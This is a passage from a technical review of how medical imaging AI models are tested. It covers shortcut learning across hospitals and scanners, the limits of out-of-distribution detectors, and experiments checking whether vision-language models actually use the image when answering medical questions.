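| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 95.4% | 77.1% | 92.0% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 83.1% |

With the shared threshold, the model missed a third of the cancers in images from the Philips device. The overall sensitivity of 83.8% does not reveal this, and balanced accuracy shows only a small gap, at 80.5% for Philips and about 84% for the other devices. After adjustment for age, breast density and other recorded differences between the women, the model's scores averaged 6.4 for Philips images, 16.6 for Siemens and 15.8 for GE.

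The evidence is weak for Blum and colleagues' suggestion that hospitals may have to stop using the model on some devices. With only 35 cancers, the 95% interval for sensitivity on the Philips device at its own threshold runs from 59.9% to 89.6%. Blum and colleagues also chose each threshold on the same mammograms they used to test it, which inflates the results for all three devices. Testers who plan to adjust the threshold at each site should do so on a separate sample of local patients and also publish the results from before the adjustment.

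Results are worth reporting by site and by device, even when the devices come from the same manufacturer. In the data from the five British services, Kelly and colleagues found a recall rate of 6.3% on one Hologic machine and 10.9% on its successor.

### Harder patients and shared shortcuts

A model can do worse at a second hospital without relying on any shortcut. Suppose it detects 95% of large pneumothoraces and 60% of small ones at any hospital. If 80% of the pneumothoraces at the first hospital are large, its sensitivity there is 88%. If only 40% are large at the second, its sensitivity falls to 74%. To check for this, the tester calculates the second hospital's sensitivity separately for large and small pneumothoraces, then averages the two figures using the first hospital's proportions. The result here is 88%, so case mix explains the whole fall. This method can adjust only for differences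 that someone has recorded.

Having doctors read the same images also helps, since they will struggle with the harder patients too. The comparison is fair only if the doctors' readings don't decide who counts as sick. In the Swiss study, the radiologists found 33 of the 35 cancers on the Philips device, but most of those cancers were counted because the radiologists had found them.

The opposite error, missing a shortcut, is more dangerous. If a shortcut works at both hospitals, as the one based on drains may, the model still scores well at the outside hospital, and testing at more hospitals might never expose the shortcut.

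The best measurement of how often outside data miss known shortcuts comes from outside medicine, in a study of language models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied models trained on SQuAD, a standard question collection, to answer questions by picking out words from a passage. For each of five known shortcuts, they split SQuAD's own test questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and measured how much accuracy fell from the first group to the second. They ranked the models once by this drop and once by their scores on five outside collections, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ.

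The ordinary in-distribution test agreed fairly well with the shortcut ranking (τ = 0.70). Among the outside datasets, agreement was above 0.8 for TriviaQA but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, so a developer who chose a model by its NaturalQuestions score would have learned almost nothing about shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues also trained new models on the outside datasets and found that they relied on the same shortcuts. The models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on them about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD.

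Oddly, TriviaQA was among the worst collections for training and the best for testing, and the team has no firm explanation. Nobody can tell from a collection's origin whether it will expose a shortcut. When the suspect feature is known, building the four test groups within the outside hospital's data is safer than relying on the model's overall score on that data.

### Accuracy on the line

When researchers test many models at home and elsewhere, the models that do best at home usually do best elsewhere too. In 2021 researchers named this pattern "accuracy on the line". To see it, they convert each accuracy with the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, Φ⁻¹, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The pattern holds if, for every model,

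Φ⁻¹(home accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(outside accuracy)

with a positive a. Many people find this reassuring. If shortcuts that fail elsewhere were common, the models that relied on them most would tend to score higher at home and lower outside, and the line would slope downwards.

Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are often more accurate on outside data too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this pattern can come from averaging over very different images. Their method, OODSelect, searches the outside data for a large subset on which the pattern reverses, and it doesn't need a record of any suspect feature.

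1. The researchers train a large number of varied models on the home data and measure each one's accuracy on home test images.
2. They run every model on every outside image and record a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each error.
3. They give each outside image a weight between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the selection is the weighted share of images it gets right.
4. A program adjusts the weights step by step to make this quantity as small as possible:

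corr(home accuracy, selected accuracy) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

5. They measure the correlation again on models that played no part in choosing the images.

The correlation uses the converted accuracies. S is the number of images the researchers want, and λ sets the penalty for selecting more or fewer.

For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four public collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormal finding. The outside data were 71,433 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single institution. The correlation between home and outside accuracy was 0.86 on all the outside X-rays. On a selected 55,000 of them (77%), it was −0.60, though an appendix table gives −0.46 for the same number of images. Smaller selections gave stronger negative correlations, about −0.99 at 10,000 images.

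Camelyon17 is a pathology benchmark that tests how well models handle a change of hospital. Models have to tell tumour from normal tissue in images of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. The team trained 944 models without using hospitals 4 and 5, then tested them on each. The correlation was 0.99 on all 129,838 images from hospital 4 and 0.80 on all 146,722 from hospital 5. It fell to −0.54 on a selected 35,000 of hospital 4's images and to −0.62 on a selected 60,000 of hospital 5's.

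The hospital 5 result is fragile because the rank correlation, which a few extreme models can't distort, was +0.28 on the same 60,000 images. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. This is true for the chest X-rays, where the rank correlation on the 55,000 images was −0.32, but not for the hospital 5 images.

### Did the search create the result?

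A sceptic will object that the program found a negative correlation only because it was designed to search for one. The better models are bound to get some of the 71,433 images wrong by chance, and selecting enough of those images will give any trend line a negative slope.

The team guarded against chance effects mainly by testing on held-out models. It chose the images using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20% and calculated the published correlations on the remaining 20%. Images that had caused errors in particular models by chance would not affect new ones in the same way. In a stricter check, the models used for choosing images and those used for testing came from different network families. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear.

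The paper also compares its selection with two others of the same size. Random selections of 55,000 X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, as expected. To check that OODSelect hadn't just collected hard cases, the other comparison used the images that the most models got wrong. The paper describes the correlation on these as near zero, but its table shows this only up to 1,000 images. The figure there is exactly 0.00, probably because the models get nearly all of the images wrong and their scores don't vary. The correlation is −0.37 at 10,000 images and 0.84 at 55,000. The comparison still supports the paper, since OODSelect's correlations at those two sizes are lower, at −0.99 and −0.46.

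These checks rule out luck and make general difficulty an unlikely explanation, but they don't establish that shortcuts are the cause. The collections also follow different labelling rules, which could explain the result. If MIMIC-CXR's labels are wrong in some consistent way, better models will disagree with them more often, and so will held-out models. The obvious check is to have radiologists re-read a sample of the selected images, but the team compared the records instead. The share of X-rays without findings was almost the same in the selection (39%) as in the full set (38%), which rules out a simple change in prevalence. The mix of sex, race, certain pleural conditions and support devices did differ. The difference in support devices may point to a shortcut, given what is known about drains, but among 55,000 images even small differences are statistically significant.

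A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from the department where some of the team work, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi warns that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That range comes from the largest selections of data with a clearly negative correlation in each of seven benchmark settings, and the highest figure is for chest X-rays. Correlations of −0.46 or −0.60 leave many exceptions to the trend, so the model that is best on the original data may not be near the worst on the new data.

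A hospital choosing between several models can still use the selected images, which the team has published, without training 1,800 models itself. If the models rank differently on the selected images than on the full set, the overall score is a poor basis for choosing between them. However, the selection suits only models trained on similar data. For vision-language models that the team had not trained on the home collections, the correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. Those models may already have been trained on both sets of images, so the high correlation is not evidence that they are free of shortcuts.

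The team also tried selecting the outside images that were least similar to the home images according to a general-purpose encoder. This consistently failed to find the negative correlations. How unfamiliar an image looks is evidently a poor guide to whether a shortcut will fail on it, which is evidence against relying on OOD detection to catch shortcuts.

### How detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

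An OOD detector gives each input a familiarity score and flags any input that scores below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of home images pass. They then report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, for which lower is better. They also report an AUC, which measures how well the score separates home images from unfamiliar ones.

Confidence-based detectors use the diagnostic model's output. The simplest takes the highest probability that the model gives to any diagnosis, on the assumption that a model will be unsure about things it has never seen. Feature-distance detectors look inside the network instead, at the list of numbers z that it computes from the image. The best-known measure is the Mahalanobis distance from the average training image of a diagnosis:

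d = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average of z over the training images with that diagnosis, and Σ describes how those images vary around that average. Differences from the average count for less along directions where the training images vary a lot. The detector calculates d for every diagnosis and keeps the smallest.

Researchers call hard cases near OOD and easy ones far OOD, but they draw the line in different places. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), near OOD means conditions from the same dataset that were left out of training, and far OOD means images from other datasets. The detector in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) had perfect scores on far OOD images, but on near OOD images its average AUC was 0.90 and it missed 29% of the unfamiliar images. An average over both kinds would be of little use to a hospital,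 since few hospitals need a program to tell a tissue slide from a chest X-ray.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. The in-distribution tasks were to classify cells in tissue slides, surgical instruments in video frames, and brain MRI scans with or without Alzheimer's disease. The near OOD images included other types of cancer, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes. The table gives AUCs for near OOD images and the average FPR95.

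| Detector | Cells | Instruments | Brain MRI | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 12% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 51% |
| Highest probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 92% |

The instrument classifier's confidence was nearly useless for identifying unfamiliar images. Among images it labelled as showing a grasper, the average probability was 79% for those from its home hospital and 94% for those of robotic surgery on pigs. Confidence was no better at identifying far OOD images. The classifier often labelled pictures of bowel polyps "no instrument" with more confidence than it had on home images, although that label was in a sense correct.

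The detector in the top row looks excellent, but Gutbrod and colleagues themselves call its results potentially misleading. It needs examples of both home and unfamiliar images to learn how to weight the network's layers, and a hospital may not have the unfamiliar ones. It also uses the early layers, which respond to colours and edges and so to the equipment. Its performance fell sharply on a different cell type from the same scanner and institution as the home data. It had largely been detecting changes of equipment, so it could miss a new disease imaged on the old scanner, which a doctor would want it to flag.

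On the brain scans, the same detector also perfectly separated out images that came from a withheld scanner or were of a different MRI type. Gutbrod and colleagues consider this useful when a model has had too little data to generalise. But at a hospital that used the withheld scanner, the detector would flag nearly every patient, whether or not the model's diagnosis was right. A tester should therefore report the model's accuracy separately for the outside images that the detector accepts and those it rejects. If accuracy is the same in both groups, the detector adds work without helping to find wrong diagnoses.

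### When the shortcut makes an input look familiar

Ming, Yin and Li (2021) began the study of how spurious correlations affect OOD detection with *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which divides unfamiliar inputs into two kinds. Spurious OOD inputs contain the misleading feature but no features of any class the model knows. Non-spurious OOD inputs contain neither.

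They trained networks to tell water birds from land birds and varied how often each kind of bird appeared against its usual background. The spurious OOD images were landscapes without birds, and the others were unrelated pictures, such as house numbers. The table shows the share of each type that a detector based on the network's output accepted as familiar (FPR95).

| Birds on their usual background | Empty landscapes that passed | Unrelated pictures that passed |
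|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 19% |
| 70% | 74% | 37% |
| 90% | 74% | 51% |

With 70% of the birds on their usual background, the network classified 94% of the empty water scenes as water birds. The background alone was enough to produce an answer, so the output contained little sign that the bird was missing. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance in the network's features, failed to flag only 0.8% of the unrelated pictures but 69% of the landscapes. This would be expected if the network relies on the background, because its features would then place an empty lake close to the water birds.

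The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of the correlation. Even at 50%, where the background predicts nothing, 60% of the landscapes passed, presumably because they look like the training images. The rise to 74% is about as large as the variation between the four training runs, though the increase for unrelated pictures is clearer.

In a model that relies on chest drains, the equivalent is a patient with a drain and a lung disease that was not in the training data. The drain could lead the model to diagnose pneumothorax confidently and also place the image among the familiar pneumothorax cases, so both types of detector would accept it. A patient with a drain and healthy lungs is even harder to detect. The training data contain a few such patients, so a detector can't be expected to flag the image as unfamiliar, although the model will get it wrong. OOD detection therefore can't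 replace the four-group test. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on the 2021 work with a detector meant for spurious correlations that nobody has identified, and reports better results than earlier methods.

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested whether detectors of unfamiliar inputs could flag images with visible marks. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without annotations, then tested on images that had them. For rulers, using a ResNet-18's highest output probability as the detection score gave an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance gave 0.77. They also covered each mark with a patch from the same image and reran the network. Some marks had made the network more confident, possibly because they resembled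 patterns that it had linked to a diagnosis in training.

A method that detects unfamiliar images well can be poor at detecting wrong diagnoses. On the ultrasound images, the Mahalanobis distance separated right from wrong diagnoses with an AUC of only 0.53, compared with 0.66 for the network's highest predicted probability. But when Anthony and Kamnitsas kept only the confident predictions, the network had classified a larger share of the remaining marked images correctly only because of the mark. These diagnoses still count as correct when measuring accuracy. Applying both detectors in turn discarded more images, but the remaining predictions were more accurate and depended less on the marks.

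How well a detector detects a mark also depends on the mark's colour. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on skin photographs with ink marks or colour charts. Most did better when the mark was similar in colour to the lesion. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. When the colour was dissimilar, AUC fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for confidence-based ones, though many of the latter already had low AUCs. Diagnostic accuracy was also lower on images with the marks that detectors tended to miss, by 20 points for purple ink and 9 points for black.

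To test whether a network's task affects which unfamiliar inputs a detector finds, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added small squares to the test images. The heart is bright on an X-ray, and the detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones. When the team darkened the heart in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to find.

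They attribute the gap to Σ in the distance formula. Colour varies a lot among ordinary skin photographs, so the detector gives little weight to colour differences, even when the colour comes from an unfamiliar ink. The same could happen with any feature that varies widely in the home data, such as contrast in images from several scanners. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to the colour of the marks narrowed the gap for several detectors. The team found those directions using images of colour charts, and the correction also worked on ink. It requires examples of a similar artefact, so a hospital can't apply it to a kind that nobody has yet collected.

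## Testing whether a model uses the image

A vision-language model may answer a question about an image from the text alone. A test set balanced for drains or scanners would then show no performance gap between its groups, because the model isn't using the image.

### How the words give the answer away

Multiple-choice options can give away the answer by themselves. The right option may be longer or more specific than the others, and a wrong one may contain a word such as "always" or "never" that makes it easy to rule out. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a program that was given only the options and some details about them, such as which collection they came from. It chose the right option 57.8% of the time on MedThinkVQA, a collection of medical image questions, compared with 20% for guessing.

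A model can also guess from how often a diagnosis is correct, without using the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-27B-text whether chest X-rays showed particular findings, without giving it the images. It answered yes to 92.6% of the questions. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, but 46.4% on 1,400 questions split almost evenly between yes and no.

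The third possibility is that the model saw a public benchmark during training and remembers it. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (March 2026) found that, without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on two medical benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. The name may have helped the model recall individual answers, or only the kind of answer that tends to be right on that benchmark.

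None of this is necessarily a fault in the model. Doctors also use the patient's history, and a full history may be enough to answer a question without the image. The problem arises when someone takes the score as a measure of how well the model interprets images.

### Removing the image

The simplest test is to ask the same questions without the images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft, September 2025) reports this test on image quizzes from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions. Clinicians who reviewed both collections judged the JAMA questions mostly answerable from the text, so the small drop there is to be expected.

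For their second test, the team used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed need the image. Some ask only "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, although guessing among five options would give 20%. If it knew the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/5 = 0.377

which makes k about 22%. GPT-5 could therefore have found the answers to roughly a fifth of these questions without the image they were supposed to need.

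GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions fell from 46.3% to 3.4%, far below chance, when the images were removed, because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but a refusal doesn't show what the model would have answered. Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because accuracy alone makes GPT-4o look more dependent on the images than any other model in the study.

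The drop in accuracy without images can also hide changes in both directions. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models 2,579 questions from Japanese licensing exams with and without the images, and sorted each pair of answers into four outcomes: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. The drop equals the share of questions answered correctly only with the image minus the share answered correctly only without it. A drop of 5 points could mean that the image helped on 5% of the questions and misled the model on none, or that it helped on 20% and misled the model on 15%.

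When the images were removed, proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 on the public health nurses' exam (May 2026). The second figure probably comes from only 36 questions, since every model's score on that exam is a multiple of 1/36. That drop may also have little to do with reading medical images, because Xun and colleagues associate this exam with tables of public health data. Models built for medicine gave many of the same correct answers without the images.

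### The Mirage scores and the text-only model

Asadi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical. They divided each model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them. Each model's ratio, averaged across the benchmarks, was between 70% and 80%. The ratio varied more by benchmark, from 60% to 99% when averaged across the models, and the medical benchmarks were near the top of that range.

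This ratio is inflated because it doesn't correct for guessing. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions in the version they used. A model that gets 70% right with the images and guesses at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, which is also a ratio of 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%, which is still high for a test of image reading.

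The study also reports that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the number of points gained by adding them. Its counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA don't fit this. The model answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and gained about 37 points with them. The counts may come from a different run.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result. GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention it. A tester who announces the missing image may therefore underestimate how much of a model's usual score could come from the text. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaves differently when it assumes an image is there, and may describe one. There is little evidence so far that a separate mechanism produces these answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) trained classifiers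 to detect them inside the models. The classifiers were 67% to 81% accurate on all examples, but only 45% to 66% accurate when the comparison was set up to reduce clues in the wording.

To test how well a model could score from text alone, the Stanford team trained a small text-only language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions from the large chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, with the images left out. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions beforehand.

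The comparison with radiologists doesn't show who is better at reading X-rays. In the reader study in *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), three radiology residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, read 200 cases, and the best scored 77.3%. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiology reports, and 36.5% of them concern absent findings. The text-only model could learn patterns in GPT-4o's questions and the usual answers from 100,000 examples. Its result does show that a model can score very well on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray. It also weakens the claim by Pal and colleagues that MedGemma exceeded expert performance by scoring 83.8% on the same 200 cases.

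Later tests still find that models score high without the image. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported the average accuracy of 13 configurations of open models on 7,706 questions from six medical collections. Removing only the image lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 54.0%, while removing only the question text lowered it to 43.8%. With the answer options alone, accuracy was 29.7%.

### Noise, blank images and a cat

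Some models refuse to answer when there is no image, so testers may supply a meaningless one. The choice of replacement can change the conclusion. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the same model on 400 questions in July 2026, using a plain grey image, an image cut into small squares and scrambled, and no image.

| Model | Real image | Grey | Scrambled | None |
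|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| The same, trained further on medical image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

Judging by the last column, the original model relies heavily on the image (its score drops 22 points) and the retrained one hardly at all (4 points). With the grey image, their scores drop 13.0 and 12.5 points. Zafar and colleagues conclude from the image-free score that the retrained model doesn't rely on the image, but the grey-image results give no reason to think it relies on the image any less than the original does. Further training may mainly have taught it to answer when the image is missing.

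In the chest X-ray audit of June 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each radiograph with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three multimodal models that normally responded to the image then answered no to every question about a finding, unless they declined to answer. Their accuracy under noise was therefore the share of answered questions whose correct answer was no, which depends on how the testers assembled the questions. One of the models, Gemma-4-26B, declined to answer for 1,599 of 1,852 cat photographs, usually explaining that "there is no chest".

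Whether a model declines to answer can also depend on how the image is degraded. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) gradually degraded images that MedGemma had judged correctly. At what the paper defines as the breaking point, the model still answered on 64.8% of noisy retinal photographs but only 16.0% of blurred ones. On skin images, it answered every time with either noise or blur (October 2026). Testing only blurred retinal photographs would have made the model seem more cautious than it was.

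### Changing the answer options

If a model answers from the options, changing them should affect its score even though the medical question stays the same. Gu and colleagues first shuffled the options of the 175 NEJM questions. They then replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from other questions. The table shows the results from September 2025. The last two columns give accuracy after they replaced all four wrong options.

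| Model | Image, original options | No image, original options | No image, shuffled | No image, replaced | Image, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% | 92.6% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 84.0% |

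The evidence from shuffling the answer options is weak. After shuffling, GPT-5 got 10 fewer of the 175 questions right without images and 8 more right with them. o4-mini's score without images didn't change. The team interprets GPT-5's loss as a sign that models rely on the position of the answer and attributes the gain partly to chance, but the two changes are about the same size.

Replacing the wrong options is more informative. When many questions ask only for the diagnosis, the options distinguish one question from another. A model that had memorised the quiz could use them to recall the answer. A model could also pick the option that the others resemble, since question writers choose wrong answers that look plausible beside the right one. Using wrong options from other questions removes both clues, and GPT-5's accuracy without images fell in steps from 37.7% to 20.0%. A general preference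 for diagnoses that are often correct in such quizzes should still have helped somewhat after the replacement, so it probably explains little of the original score.

With the image, accuracy rose to 90.9%. Unrelated diagnoses are easier to rule out, so this increase is not evidence that the model made more use of the image.

The team also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", the most honest choice when the image is missing. GPT-5's accuracy without the image rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. A model that never picks "Unknown" is choosing among four options instead of five, which alone raises its chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%. The paper describes the rise as consistent across models, but o3's score fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.

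Wang and colleagues have better evidence that the wording of options matters. They took 306 questions whose correct option was clearly longer or more specific than the others and had GPT-5.4 edit the options to close the gap while keeping the same correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average across 17 model configurations, and models chose the edited wrong option 9.5 points more often. Some edits may also have made a wrong option more medically plausible, though human reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits valid.

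### Showing another patient's image

A swap test gives the model a real medical image that changes the correct answer. For their fifth test, Gu and colleagues chose 40 NEJM questions whose answers depend closely on the image. They replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. They found the substitutes through Google's image search and checked each by hand.

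GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the original images to 51.7% with the substitutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%.

The paper interprets these drops as a brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the image and repeated the original answer would have scored 0% on the substitutes, and random guessing would have scored 20%. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, and even with only 40 questions, the 95% interval starts at about 37%, so it clearly used the new images much of the time. The team acknowledges that the substitutes may also have been harder to read.

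It would help to know how often the models' wrong answers were the ones that had been correct for the original image. In one published example, the team replaced an image of dermatomyositis (a disease of the skin and muscles) with one of porphyria, and four of the five models still answered dermatomyositis. In another, the team replaced an image of a brain malformation with one of an aneurysm, and all five models chose Paget disease, which was wrong for both images.

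Selecting substitute images automatically is riskier, because an image whose own question has a different answer doesn't necessarily change the answer to the question being asked. Zafar and colleagues used software to find a look-alike whose recorded answer differed, and report that the swap lowered models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 on general ones. The small drop on medical benchmarks could be partly because the right answer often stayed the same, rather than because models ignored their images. A few substitutes may even have been the same picture, since some pairs in the training pools they built with the same method had a similarity of 1.00.

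### Same label, opposite label

The chest X-ray audit avoids that problem by controlling the label. Lotfinia and colleagues put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight openly available systems. For the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced each X-ray in two ways. A same-label swap uses an X-ray from a different patient for whom the answer is the same, such as another patient with pneumothorax, while an opposite-label swap uses one from a patient for whom the answer is reversed.

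They calculated three rates from the questions a system had answered correctly with the original image.

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change after an opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR).

For Qwen3-VL-32B, the UAR was 74.3, so 25.7% of its correct answers changed just because the patient did. Its OFR was 48.4. The premium is therefore

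48.4 − (100 − 74.3) = 22.7

A system that always gives the same answer has a UAR of 100 and an OFR of 0, so its premium is 0. A perfect reader would score 100 on both. The premium also equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement images, as a percentage, so a premium of 22.7 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 61%.

| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
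| Classifier on RAD-DINO features (image only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores image |
| Two text-only models | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores image |

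LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, said yes whenever it gave an answer. Mistral changed its answers about equally often under either swap, so its answers didn't follow the label. It said yes to only 8.4% of the questions about findings. The team ran a compressed 4-bit version without comparing it with the original, so the full model may behave differently. All the systems stayed in the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert.

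Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the groups. MedGemma-27B-text, a text-only model, scored 55.3% on all the questions it answered, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). On the 1,976 questions that need the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's, counting only questions both had answered.

An OFR near 50 doesn't mean that a model ignored half of the images, because it may have used the new X-ray but misread it. But the results for individual findings suggest that some answers depend mostly on the question. The four systems that use the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Three of the four changed only 2% to 6% on atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung).

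A high premium doesn't rule out a shortcut inside the image, either. The replacement X-rays match on the label only, so they can differ in the devices they show. A model that detects only chest drains would do well, because most patients without a pneumothorax have no drain. The swap shows whether the answer depends on something in the image, but a tester still needs the four test groups to find out whether that is the disease.

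### Hiding the marked region

The most specific intervention hides the part of the image that should decide the answer. In 452 of the audit's cases, a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the boxed area, 33.5% of correct answers changed for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 29.8% for Gemma-4-26B, 17.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 6.3% for the RAD-DINO classifier.

A black rectangle can change a model's answer wherever it is placed, so the team also hid an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. Hiding this control area changed 13.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers, only 4.0 percentage points less than hiding the marked region. For Gemma-4-26B, the difference was 19.8 points. The mirrored rectangle may be too strict a control when the disease affects both lungs, because it can also hide evidence.

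The RAD-DINO classifier shows why a low figure is hard to interpret. It receives no question text and had the highest swap premium, so it certainly uses the image. Yet hiding the box changed fewer answers for this classifier than for any other system that uses the image. It may have relied on signs elsewhere in the image, which could be legitimate evidence or a shortcut.

Radiologists also kept many of their answers when the box was hidden. On 100 cases with the finding present, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and another changed 13.3%. This was partly because many boxes seemed to miss the main location of the finding. Two radiologists checked 120 boxes, and one thought 58 covered that location while the other thought 47 did. Without radiologists for comparison, someone could easily have taken the models' rates of 17% to 34% as proof that they look in the wrong place.

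A model's stated confidence is no substitute for this test. Qwen3-VL-32B's average stated confidence was 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the box was hidden and 93.5% for those that didn't.

### Comparing models with radiologists

Two board-certified radiologists read 200 cases from the audit, half with the finding and half without, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that use the image detected findings about as often as the radiologists did, but they also reported a finding in 40% to 49% of the patients who didn't have it.

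The ranking was different on 80 cases in which the finding was always present. The majority answer of three radiologists was right in 76.3% of cases, the text-only MedGemma was right in 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med-7B was right in 100% because it always said yes. Beating radiologists on a test therefore means little unless the test includes enough patients without the finding.

The comparison on the balanced set also has weaknesses. The radiologists saw the X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 by 224, which probably favoured the radiologists. Software extracted many of the labels from the original reports. The audit included no proprietary models, but anyone with access to one could run the swaps, since they need only the model's answers.

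### Deleting the questions that models answer without the image

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing existing benchmarks. They ask every candidate model all the questions without images, delete each question that at least one model gets right, and then compare the models on the remaining questions with images. In the March 2026 study, the candidates were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. B-Clean reduced the MicroVQA benchmark from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

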